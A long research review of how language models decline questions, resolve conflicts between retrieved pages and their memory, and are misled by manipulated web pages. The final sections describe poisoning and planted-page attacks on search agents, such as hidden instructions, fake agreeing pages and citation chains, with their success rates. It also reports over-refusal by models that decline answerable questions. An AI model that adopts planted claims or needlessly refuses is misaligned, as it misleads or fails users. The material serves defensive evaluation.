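Restricting when "I don't know" earns a reward reduced refusals and improved accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the full method declined 16.8% of questions and got 44.8% right. When "I don't know" always earned 0.5, it declined 53.1% and got only 30.6% right. The full method still causes some needless refusals. Within five attempts, the models trained only on right answers could solve about a quarter of the questions that BAPO's models declined.

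In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave "I don't know" a fixed reward of only 0.05, compared with 1 for a right answer, and the model ended up declining 99.9% of questions. GRPO magnifies this small reward, as it does a small search penalty. If every attempted answer in a group is wrong, an "I don't know" worth 0.05 gets the same advantage as one worth 0.5.

One training method rewards a model for declining to answer, and the reward is larger for questions the model could rarely answer already. If p is the share of attempts the model gets right, the basic reward is 1 − p^0.2, which is 0.13 for a question it gets right half the time and 0.45 for one it gets right 5% of the time. The method lowers the reward if the model starts declining too often overall. It was tested on a model that had first learned to search from 5,000 examples. Compared with training that gave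 no reward for declining, wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9% of all questions, and right answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

Both methods teach a model to recognise when its own search has failed, but a failed search doesn't mean that the answer is unknown. An agent should say "I couldn't find this" instead of "nobody knows", so that the user can decide whether to look elsewhere. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to make its refusals more useful by also asking for the missing information or naming it.

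### Reasoning and declining

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models that reason before answering decline unanswerable questions less often, even though reasoning gives them more chance to notice the problem. They compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5. The reasoning versions correctly declined 24% less often on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where their answers to ordinary questions had improved. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't tell the user.

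The two reasoning models date from early 2025, but newer open models have the same problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six families with up to 32 billion parameters. Half the questions came from AbstentionBench and half were school mathematics problems, some with a number removed. Reasoning models were worse at declining than at answering, while the ordinary versions of the same models were better at declining. The reasoning models typically identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning.

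The researchers then trained four small models with a reward that penalised reasoning past that point. Correct declining rose by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. This suggests that overconfidence comes from what developers reward, and that reasoning needn't cause it.

Evidence on larger commercial models is more limited. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 declined unsuitable robot instructions less often at higher reasoning settings. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They tested the models only at high reasoning effort, so their results can't show whether reasoning helped or hurt. When the right answer was among the options, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, while a model listed as ChatGPT Astra abstained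 63.0% of the time.

When Wilcox and colleagues replaced the right option with a wrong one, models abstained only 5 percentage points more often on average. Only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a statistically significant increase, of about 11 points each. The models differed far more in how readily they abstained than in how well they noticed that no option was right. In many of the cases where they abstained, a model with a search tool should search instead, since the answers are in published papers.

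Models can also decline too often after retrieval. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 26% of the questions it could have answered from the retrieved text, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

### Whether to ask first or act first

Developers disagree with some researchers about how readily a model should ask. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) quotes a new section of Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 that tells Claude to make a reasonable attempt when a request leaves out minor details, rather than ask about them first. Claude should ask at the start only if the request is "genuinely unanswerable without the missing information", such as when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a search, a calendar or another tool could resolve the ambiguity, Claude should try that before asking.

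Tao and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can send every later step of a search in the wrong direction. In their test, agents that searched and then asked did best, which supports part of Anthropic's guidance. But a model told to act first may never ask. Claude Opus 4.7 asked an average of 0.58 questions per task, although the tasks contained an average of 2.2 ambiguities. However, the researchers ran the model outside Anthropic's app, and the ambiguities changed the answer, so they were not the minor details that the prompt refers to.

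Whether a model should guess or ask depends on what happens after a wrong guess. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user means the country of Georgia, a right answer earns 1 point, an uncorrected wrong answer loses 2, and asking subtracts 0.1. On average, guessing scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, and asking scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But if the user would notice a wrong guess at once, and correcting it subtracts only 0.2, guessing scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94, slightly better than asking.

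*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a method called REVOIR. The model lists several things the user might mean, estimates how much a reply to its question would improve its answer, and asks only if the improvement would justify the question. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods did not adapt in this way, and ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings.

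On household tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, about 6 points more than an agent that always asked. So asking at every opportunity isn't the best policy, even when users hold information that the agent needs. But the users in both tests were simulated, and a real person might give up on an assistant that keeps asking questions, or accept a wrong answer without checking it.

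Users can correct a model's wrong assumption only if they notice it. Someone who asks for the capital of Georgia, meaning the US state, will see at once that Tbilisi is wrong. But if they ask for Georgia's tax deadline, they may not realise that the date they get is for the country. If the model doesn't ask which Georgia the user means, it can at least say in its answer which one it assumed.

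## When a retrieved page contradicts the model's memory, which one wins?

A page that contradicts a model's memory may be right because the world has changed since training, or wrong because it is outdated, mistaken or dishonest. This contradiction is one of three kinds of "knowledge conflict" in a 2024 survey by Rongwu Xu and colleagues, whose classification *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) uses. In the other two, retrieved pages contradict each other, or the model's memory contradicts itself, so that its answer changes with the wording of the question.

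### Which source should win

Neither source should always win. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how to weigh them.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. From memory, the model is 90% sure of A, which leaves 10% for B. It then retrieves a page from a source that is right 80% of the time, and the page gives B. This could have come about in two ways:

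- B is right and so is the page: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
- A is right and the page is wrong: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

The chance that B is right is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. The model should still prefer A, but with much less confidence than before.

If the fact may have changed since training, the model might be only 50% sure of A. The same page then makes B 80% likely, since the weight for B is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 and the weight for A is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. With these numbers, the model should use the page's answer whenever it is less than 80% sure of its own.

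A second page can also make the retrieved answer more likely than the remembered one. Suppose the model is again 90% sure of A, and another page, equally reliable and independent of the first, also gives B. The two products become 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.064 and 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.036, so B is 64% likely. If the second page copied the first, B stays at 31%, because the copy would repeat the claim whether or not it was true.

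Agreement between independent pages is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. Suppose the model gives ten alternatives to its own answer, including B, a 1% chance each, and a page that is wrong is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. Two independent pages that both give B make B about 94% likely, because two separate mistakes would rarely match. Someone can fake this agreement by planting the same claim on several websites.

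The more likely answer may still be too uncertain to give. Under the scoring used for the expected-value rule, a model should answer only if its answer is more than two-thirds likely to be right. In the two-answer example, A is 69% likely after one page, so it is barely worth giving. After the second independent page, B is ahead but only 64% likely, so the model should look for a third source or decline.

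The same calculation applies to the finance minister whose name a model knew with 98% confidence at its cutoff. Fourteen months later, that confidence should have dropped to 77%. If a page that is right 95% of the time names someone else, the new name is 85% likely to be correct. A model that ignored the elapsed time and stayed at 98% would give the new name only a 28% chance and keep the old one.

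### How researchers create conflicts

Early experiments suggested that models cling to their memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. One edited passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers measured this tendency with a memorization ratio:

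memorization ratio = memory answers ÷ (memory answers + passage answers)

When the answer in a retrieved passage was replaced with a different name, a model trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models did this more often. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that it happened less often when the system retrieved more passages and all of them contained the substituted name.

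Swapping names in a passage to make it false leaves clues that something is wrong. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a passage that calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions its Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington anyway. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a false answer, such as one naming Jeff Dean, instead of Demis Hassabis, as chief scientist of Google DeepMind. When such a passage was the only evidence, models readily gave its false answer.

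When models received one passage that contradicted their memory and another that agreed with it, they tended to keep their original answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of it is reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, two equally reliable pages that disagree cancel each other out, so a model that was 90% sure of A should still be 90% sure. Keeping the answer is a bias only if the model also discounts opposing pages that are more reliable or more numerous than the pages that support its answer.

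In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong the page was. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names, along with a text that answered each one. They then changed the answer in the text to different degrees, multiplying some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. A name such as Bob Green became Rob Greene in the mildest version and Blob Lawnface in the most absurd.

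When a model's memory was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o gave the page's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the page was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time, so Opus resisted wrong pages more often without rejecting noticeably more correct ones.

The models followed a page less often when its error was larger or when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in confidence, the rate at which they followed the page fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and subject. Models should rely less on the page as their confidence rises, but this change was much more gradual than it would be under Bayes' rule. A model that applied the rule would switch from the page to its memory once its confidence passed a certain level.

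Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with and without the page, then kept the answer with the higher score. The score was based on how high an answer's token probability ranked among answers produced the same way, with or without the page. This raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the system also rejected more correct pages.

### Three kinds of situation

The early studies seem to disagree about whether models are stubborn or gullible. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that they put models in different situations, and defines three "regimes":

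| Regime | Situation | What mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model sees one page, and nothing brings up its own answer | How coherent and assertive the page is |
| 2 | The model's own answer and a page that contradicts it are both in play | How well the model knows the fact |
| 3 | The task specifies which source to use | The instruction |

The paper tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, divided into three equal groups by the popularity of their subjects. Each false source was a single sentence, such as one that named the wrong director of a film. In the first setup, the sentence came just before the question. In the second, the model answered the question, and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source that contradicted the answer. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the model had instructions to use either only the document or its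 own knowledge.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column covers the instruction to use its own knowledge.

| Model | Regime 1, obscure | Regime 1, popular | Regime 2, obscure | Regime 2, popular | Regime 3, own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
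| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Popularity made the largest difference in the second regime. Llama's rate fell from 0.846 for the obscure subjects to 0.538 for the popular ones, and the rates of Claude, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek fell by 0.21 to 0.24. Gemini's rate hardly changed, but it could resist the false sentence when told to use its own knowledge. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time.

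The first regime is the most worrying by the Bayesian standard. Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted a single unsourced sentence almost every time, even about popular subjects. They resisted more often after stating their own answers, although repeating what a model already knows adds no evidence. Part of the change may come from the wording of the second prompt, which told the model that the sources disagreed.

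Popularity is only a rough measure of what a model knows. When shown no false sentence, the models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct memory for a false sentence to contradict. In another version of the second regime, the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer. Llama then accepted the false sentence more often when that answer had been wrong (83.0%) than when it had been right (56.6%), as one would want.

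Jeripity Venkata did not vary source quality in the first regime, and bases the claim that coherence decides the outcome there on a comparison of earlier studies. Most of the questions are about films, books and other creative works, whose directors and authors don't change, so the results don't show what these models do when a page reports that a fact has changed since training.

### When the task calls for one source

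The right source can also depend on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of an article wants its claims, even if they are wrong, while someone who asks whether the article is accurate wants the model to draw on other knowledge. Sun and colleagues tested this by keeping the facts the same and changing the task.

They first looked for questions that a model answered the same way when they were reworded. For each question, they prepared a passage that agreed with the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. One question was about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model's answer was a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, the plausible passage might give Mars's gravity as the cause, and the absurd one a dance party.

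Contradictions hardly affected the easiest task, which was to copy a sentence from the passage. When the models had to answer using only the passage, all six did worse if it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its memory, so its memory interfered even though the instructions were to use only the passage.

Contradictory passages also lowered accuracy when the models had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not this pattern. A plausible false passage is especially harmful when the model should answer from memory, because the model has less reason to reject it.

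Some of the plausible passages were true, however. The passages came from question sets where a question can have several acceptable answers, and the memory task counted any answer except the model's original one as an error. The 33.7% measures how poorly GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to use its memory, but it may overstate how often the model adopted a falsehood.

GPT-5.5 did much better at a similar task in *Three Regimes*, where it gave the false answer only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. It is a newer model, but the test was also easier because the false source was one sentence and the prompt warned that the document might contain errors. The same instruction may fail when the false source is a well-written page.

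Conflicts can also distort research, because many studies use a language model to grade answers. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. A model repeated this advice, as its task required, and the passage supported the reference answer that toothache can be treated at home. GPT-4o still marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with one another.

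### Wording, repetition and recency

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), the newest broad comparison, tests 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For example, one prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Other prompts test facts about athletes, authors, companies and official languages.

Larger models gave the memory answer more often, partly because the smaller ones had never learned some of the facts. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the memory answer clearly more often for countries with frequently used names. The effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they had seen enough text to know even the less familiar countries well. Popularity is therefore a less dependable guide than *Three Regimes* suggests.

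Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on the share of answers that came from memory. It lowered that share by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct version of Ministral 3. A coherent passage supporting the false claim made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 points.

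The wording of the question made the largest difference. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never answered from memory when the prompt ended with an ordinary question, but did so 95.0% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the same phrase for another country. Irrelevant text also had an effect, but not a predictable one. A paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in one older model and lowered it by 38.8 points in another.

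In Pythia, a family of models from 2023, stating the false claim twice instead of once raised the share of false answers to 85–97% at every size. Under Bayes' rule, the repetition should have had no effect, because the copy contained no new evidence. Sun and colleagues also found that when a passage was repeated, their models' errors tended to favour the answer that appeared most often. A model that responds to repetition this way would treat ten websites that copied one press release as ten separate sources.

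Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models raw text to complete, without the formatting assistants normally receive, so these percentages won't carry over directly to a chat. They are still a good reason to distrust any study that calls a model stubborn or gullible after testing only one wording.

Models can also give too much weight to how recent a source is. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models text summaries, numerical data and forecasts from outside tools that supported incompatible conclusions. The models followed the most recent source more consistently than the one described as most reliable. Recency matters when a fact changes quickly, but a new page from an unreliable site can still be worse than an old one from a reliable site.

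### When an up-to-date page loses

Most of these experiments use false pages, so a model that sticks to its memory does well. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tests the opposite case with 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, which is later than the stated training cutoffs of the models tested. GPT-5.6 Luna and six configurations of open models all received the same search results, which always included a page with the current answer.

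Models usually followed the page. On plain questions such as which club a footballer plays for, 85.8% to 95.4% of answers were current. Many of the failures happened because the model didn't open the page. When models relied only on the short extracts in the search results, 6.4% of their answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it.

That comparison covers different questions, but a smaller experiment supports it. The researchers asked models whether 50 outdated claims about sport were accurate. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the right page, and none when the same page was already in the prompt. Its errors therefore came from not having read the evidence. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it sometimes kept the old answer even with the current page in its input.

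An outdated page can also reinforce an outdated memory. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna searched once, opened no pages and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The model's memory, the user's claim and the cited article seemed to be three reasons to believe Chriss still had the job, but all three were based on the same outdated fact.

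### Memory heads and context heads

Researchers have also examined which parts of a model produce each answer. A model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models prompts stating that the capital of France is Rome and then asking for the capital. In GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1,200 heads, some heads in the later layers mainly supplied "Paris" from memory, while others mainly copied "Rome" from the prompt. The researchers call the first group memory heads and the second context heads.

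This suggested a simple way to control which source the model uses, by switching off the heads that favour the other one. Across eight models, this raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%, depending on which heads were switched off.

The method is less reliable than these results suggest, because the same head can promote the remembered answer in one context and the prompt's answer in another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested a small Gemma model with two kinds of false source. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the false source was a single sentence, then removed the same heads when it was a coherent passage. The table shows how that probability changed in each case.

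| Head removed | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

For half of the heads, the effect reversed. A developer who had tested only single sentences might remove the head in layer 9 to make the model rely more on its sources, and find that it relied less on full-length pages.

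Li and colleagues explain that a head's role depends on the input it gets from earlier layers, which differs between a sentence and a passage. Removing several heads can be worse than removing a few, because each removal changes the input to later heads. In one test, the original model gave the wanted answer a probability of 0.03. The probability was 0.24 with the three most useful heads removed, but only 0.14 with ten removed.

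Their own method, JuICE, uses only heads that help with every kind of conflict tested. It runs the model twice, recording these heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. This mostly avoids the interference, but the developer still has to choose the heads using examples of the conflicts they expect.

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal state rather than individual heads. They found a direction for the adjustment by taking the difference between the model's average state when it saw only a question and its average state when it also saw a contradictory passage. Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's state favours memory, and subtracting it favours the passage. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding it raised memory answers from 33.7% to 56.8%, and subtracting it raised passage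 answers from 49.4% to 55.5%. JuICE achieved 53.4% and 54.5% in the same comparison. The direction also helped models use retrieved documents and past conversations, so it may be less tied to one kind of conflict than single heads are.

Even a perfect control of this kind would not determine which source is right. A setting that makes the model accept a new minister's name also makes it accept a false one, so the system needs a separate way to estimate how reliable the page is and how likely the fact is to have changed.

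The conflict often seems to be resolved late in the model's layers. Walters and colleagues gave models prompts that named a footballer's old club and contained a page naming the new one. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the new club had typically ranked above the old one for several of the later layers before falling behind near the end, so the page had influenced the model but not enough to determine its answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) likewise traces contradictions within a model's own memory to the last few layers. Its results suggest, though not conclusively, that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the prompt determines which one the model outputs.

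### Should the model mention the conflict?

If the losing answer still has a fair chance of being right, the model should usually tell the user about it. In the first Bayesian example, a reply that gives only A leaves out B, which has a 31% chance of being right. One extra sentence lets the user check, and the user may have information the model lacks, such as which of two documents is newer.

Mentioning every contradiction would be tiresome, though. If a government website names a new minister, the user gains little from hearing that the model remembered the old one. The model should mention the conflict when the answer it didn't choose is likely enough, and different enough, to affect what the user does.

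Current models often fail to mention that a document contradicts their memory. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions that all five could answer reliably from memory. Each model received a document that supported a wrong answer, chose from several options and justified its choice in two to four sentences. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often.

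The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model gave the document's wrong answer without comment. Sometimes a model, most noticeably Gemini or Qwen, pointed out the conflict but gave the wrong answer anyway. Gemini and the two open models also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification. Many apps hide the reasoning, so users of these models would miss some of the warnings.

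The researchers then tried more realistic requests. One document contained a false claim about treating chest injuries, and the user asked for help with either personal study notes or an emergency department's protocol. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to decline such requests, while GPT-5.4 more often completed them and corrected the claim. Only these two models were less willing to comply when the stakes were higher. Correcting the claim is usually more helpful if the correction is easy to see, because the user gets both the text and the warning.

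The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to question. The method explains part of this pattern. The same five models rated the plausibility, so a document that contradicted something they failed to recall would get a high rating and no warning. Still, when a page is convincing, the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that it is right.

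Models also do poorly when both sides of a conflict are in their input. Sun and colleagues gave them one passage that agreed with their memory and one that contradicted it, and expected them to present both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd. Luo and colleagues did not use a system prompt to tell the models to report contradictions, so a developer might get more warnings by asking for them.

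## How easily can a manipulated web page change the answer?

In *Three Regimes*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted a single unsourced sentence almost every time. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to exploit this to sell a product or spread propaganda. A manipulated source is a page or document that someone has written or altered to make a model give the answer they want. Researchers measure its effect by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model's answer promotes the manipulator's claim.

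### False evidence and planted instructions

A manipulated page can contain false evidence, such as an invented study that makes a supplement look effective. It can also contain instructions telling the model to do something the user never asked for, which security researchers call prompt injection. A model that ignores all such instructions may still base its answer on the page's false claims.

How easily a manipulator can change the answer also depends on where they plant the text. To poison a private document store, they need a way to add documents to it, for example as an employee or by editing a public site that the store copies. On the open web, anyone can publish, but the page has to rank highly enough in a search engine to reach the model, and genuine pages usually appear next to it.

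The best-known result on document stores comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose a wrong answer for each of a set of questions, such as Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI, and added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 texts. They had no access to the store's contents, the retrieval software or the model. On the Natural Questions dataset, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. Five texts can be enough because the model reads only the few texts that best match the question, and the planted ones can make up much of that selection. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now outdated, and the system didn't run further searches of its own.

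Results on planted instructions conflict. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that one retrieved document could make nearly all of the 11 models tested give a fixed answer to unrelated questions. In a test of web search published the same year, hidden instructions almost never worked, but false evidence often did.

### SearchGEO

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, called SearchGEO. The researchers gave 13 models 44 requests for a recommendation, 11 each in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Topics included supplements, investment funds, tenants' rights and password managers. For each request, the researchers invented a brand for the planted pages to promote.

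The researchers saved the real Google results for each request and ran every model once on the unaltered results. They also ran six versions in which planted entries replaced either the top result or the top three, so each model faced 264 manipulated cases. The models could search again, and follow-up searches on other matters returned genuine live results. The researchers published nothing on the real web.

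A language model judged whether each final answer recommended the invented brand. After the researchers corrected one faulty verdict, none of the 572 answers based on unchanged results recommended the brand. The table shows how often each kind of manipulation worked.

| What the researchers planted | Results replaced | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
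| Hidden false facts | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the search extract only | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that looked authoritative | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Pages that seemed to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A chain of pages citing one another | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Across all six versions, the manipulation's success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. These overall rates depend heavily on which versions are included, because three of the six hardly ever worked. In the last three rows alone, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand 55% of the time. Each figure for a single model and version is based on 44 answers, so one answer changes it by 2.3 percentage points.

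The subject also made a large difference. Citation chains worked in 65.7% of cases about consumer technology, 42.0% about law, 23.1% about health and 18.2% about finance.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested, which could have distorted the results. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a sample of the planted pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results changed. Opus also judged a sample of the answers and gave the same verdict as GPT-5.4-mini on every one.

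### Why agreement worked better than hidden text

Gemini 3 Flash adopted hidden factual claims eight times as often as hidden instructions. The researchers hid both in the same way, so the difference came from the content. Chen and colleagues explain that safety training mostly teaches models to recognise and refuse instructions. A false claim about a product looks like the information the model was searching for, so this training doesn't lead the model to reject it.

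Agreement between pages is good evidence only if the pages are independent. One manipulator planted all of these pages, though they seemed to come from different authors and different kinds of site. Adding a citation chain gave the claim an apparently authoritative origin. For all ten models outside the Gemini family, this worked at least as often as agreement alone, which suggests that most models are more likely to recommend an unfamiliar brand when some authority seems to support it.

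The last two versions in the table also replaced three results instead of one, so the table doesn't prove that agreement was the cause. A further test with Gemini 3 Flash separated the effect of the number of entries from the effect of their variety. The success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two different sources that seemed to agree, and to 77% with three. When the researchers repeated the same authoritative-looking source two or three times, the success rate barely changed.

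Gemini 3 Flash was harder to mislead than the older Pythia models, for which stating a false claim twice was enough. It apparently gave no extra weight to an exact copy, but it did not account for the possibility that several different pages came from the same person.

### When a failed attack still changes the answer

An answer can move towards the manipulator's aim without recommending the brand, for example by treating it as a serious option. To measure this, a judge scored each answer from 0 (in line with a reference answer) to 1 (fully in line with the manipulator's aim). The researchers then compared each score with the one the same model got for the same request when the search results were unchanged. They counted a rise of at least 0.3 as a silent shift.

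Silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of the failed citation-chain attacks, 8.8% of the failed attacks with apparent agreement, and 2.5–2.7% of the failed attacks that used hidden text or false extracts. The hidden-text and false-extract attacks lowered the average score slightly, so their silent shifts probably reflect ordinary variation between answers. Variation of that size does not explain most of the 15.0%. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never recommended an invented brand, had silent shifts in 8 of its 264 cases.

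Readers may sometimes notice a successful attack. A model that didn't know about the manipulation rated the credibility of the answers from 0 to 1, giving an average of 0.39 to those that recommended the invented brand and 0.79 to the rest. The models that had written the answers were worse at detecting the problem. In consumer technology, they gave their own manipulated answers 0.61, while the outside model gave them 0.30.

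The number of searches did not predict how well a model resisted manipulation. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches per case and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 and recommended the invented brand in 9.1% of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied more on memory. Claude often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others, but in a separate test it also rejected genuine software.

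### A test that reverses the order

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) found almost the opposite order of models. They ran a web search for each of 225 real products in 15 categories, mostly in Chinese, and saved ten pages per search. In the top three pages, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and left the rest unchanged. Twelve models then read the ten pages and made ranked recommendations. They counted an attack as successful if the invented brand appeared anywhere in the answer.

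Success ranged from 13.3% to 73.8%, with an average of 42.7%. In 57% of the successful cases, the model ranked the invented brand first. Four models took part in both tests:

| Model | SearchGEO | One Polluted Page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 13.3% |

The kind of page probably explains part of the reversal. The altered pages in the second test were genuine apart from the brand name, so they contained few signs of fabrication. When Luo and Chen replaced whole pages with invented reviews, 11 of the 12 models recommended the invented brand more often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it less often. This fits SearchGEO, where Claude seemed good at recognising fabricated sources.

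The models in the second test also couldn't search again. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B both endorsed invented brands less often when they could search and open pages themselves than when they received the top pages all at once. Language is a less likely explanation, because 8 of the 12 models came within 10 points of their Chinese results when retested in English on three categories.

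So neither test is a good guide to which assistant is safest. A developer would have to test a model with its own search tool and the kinds of page its users are likely to need.

The two groups also found opposite effects of reasoning. Luo and Chen found that two small models did 18 and 9 percentage points better with reasoning turned off. Bi and colleagues found that reasoning reduced endorsements of invented brands by 10 points in Kimi-K3 and 16 in Qwen3.8-27B. Reasoning may help more when a model can respond to a suspicious result by searching again, but the studies also tested different models, which could explain the difference.

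Newer models remain vulnerable even when they can search freely. In the test by Bi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol endorsed an invented brand in 30–52% of the cases where they encountered it, depending on how well the planted pages disguised the claim. Ten models scored an average of 1.02 out of 2 for recognising the false evidence when claims were made without support, but 0.33 when the claims appeared to have supporting evidence.

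### How much one page can do, and where

The title *One Polluted Page Is Enough* refers to a smaller test of six open models in the electronics and appliance categories. When the one altered page was the top result, the two most vulnerable models recommended the invented brand in 27% of cases, and the most resistant model did so in about 2%. When the page ranked second to tenth, the average was 1–4%. SearchGEO found no significant effect of position, but it tested this with three planted entries and only one model.

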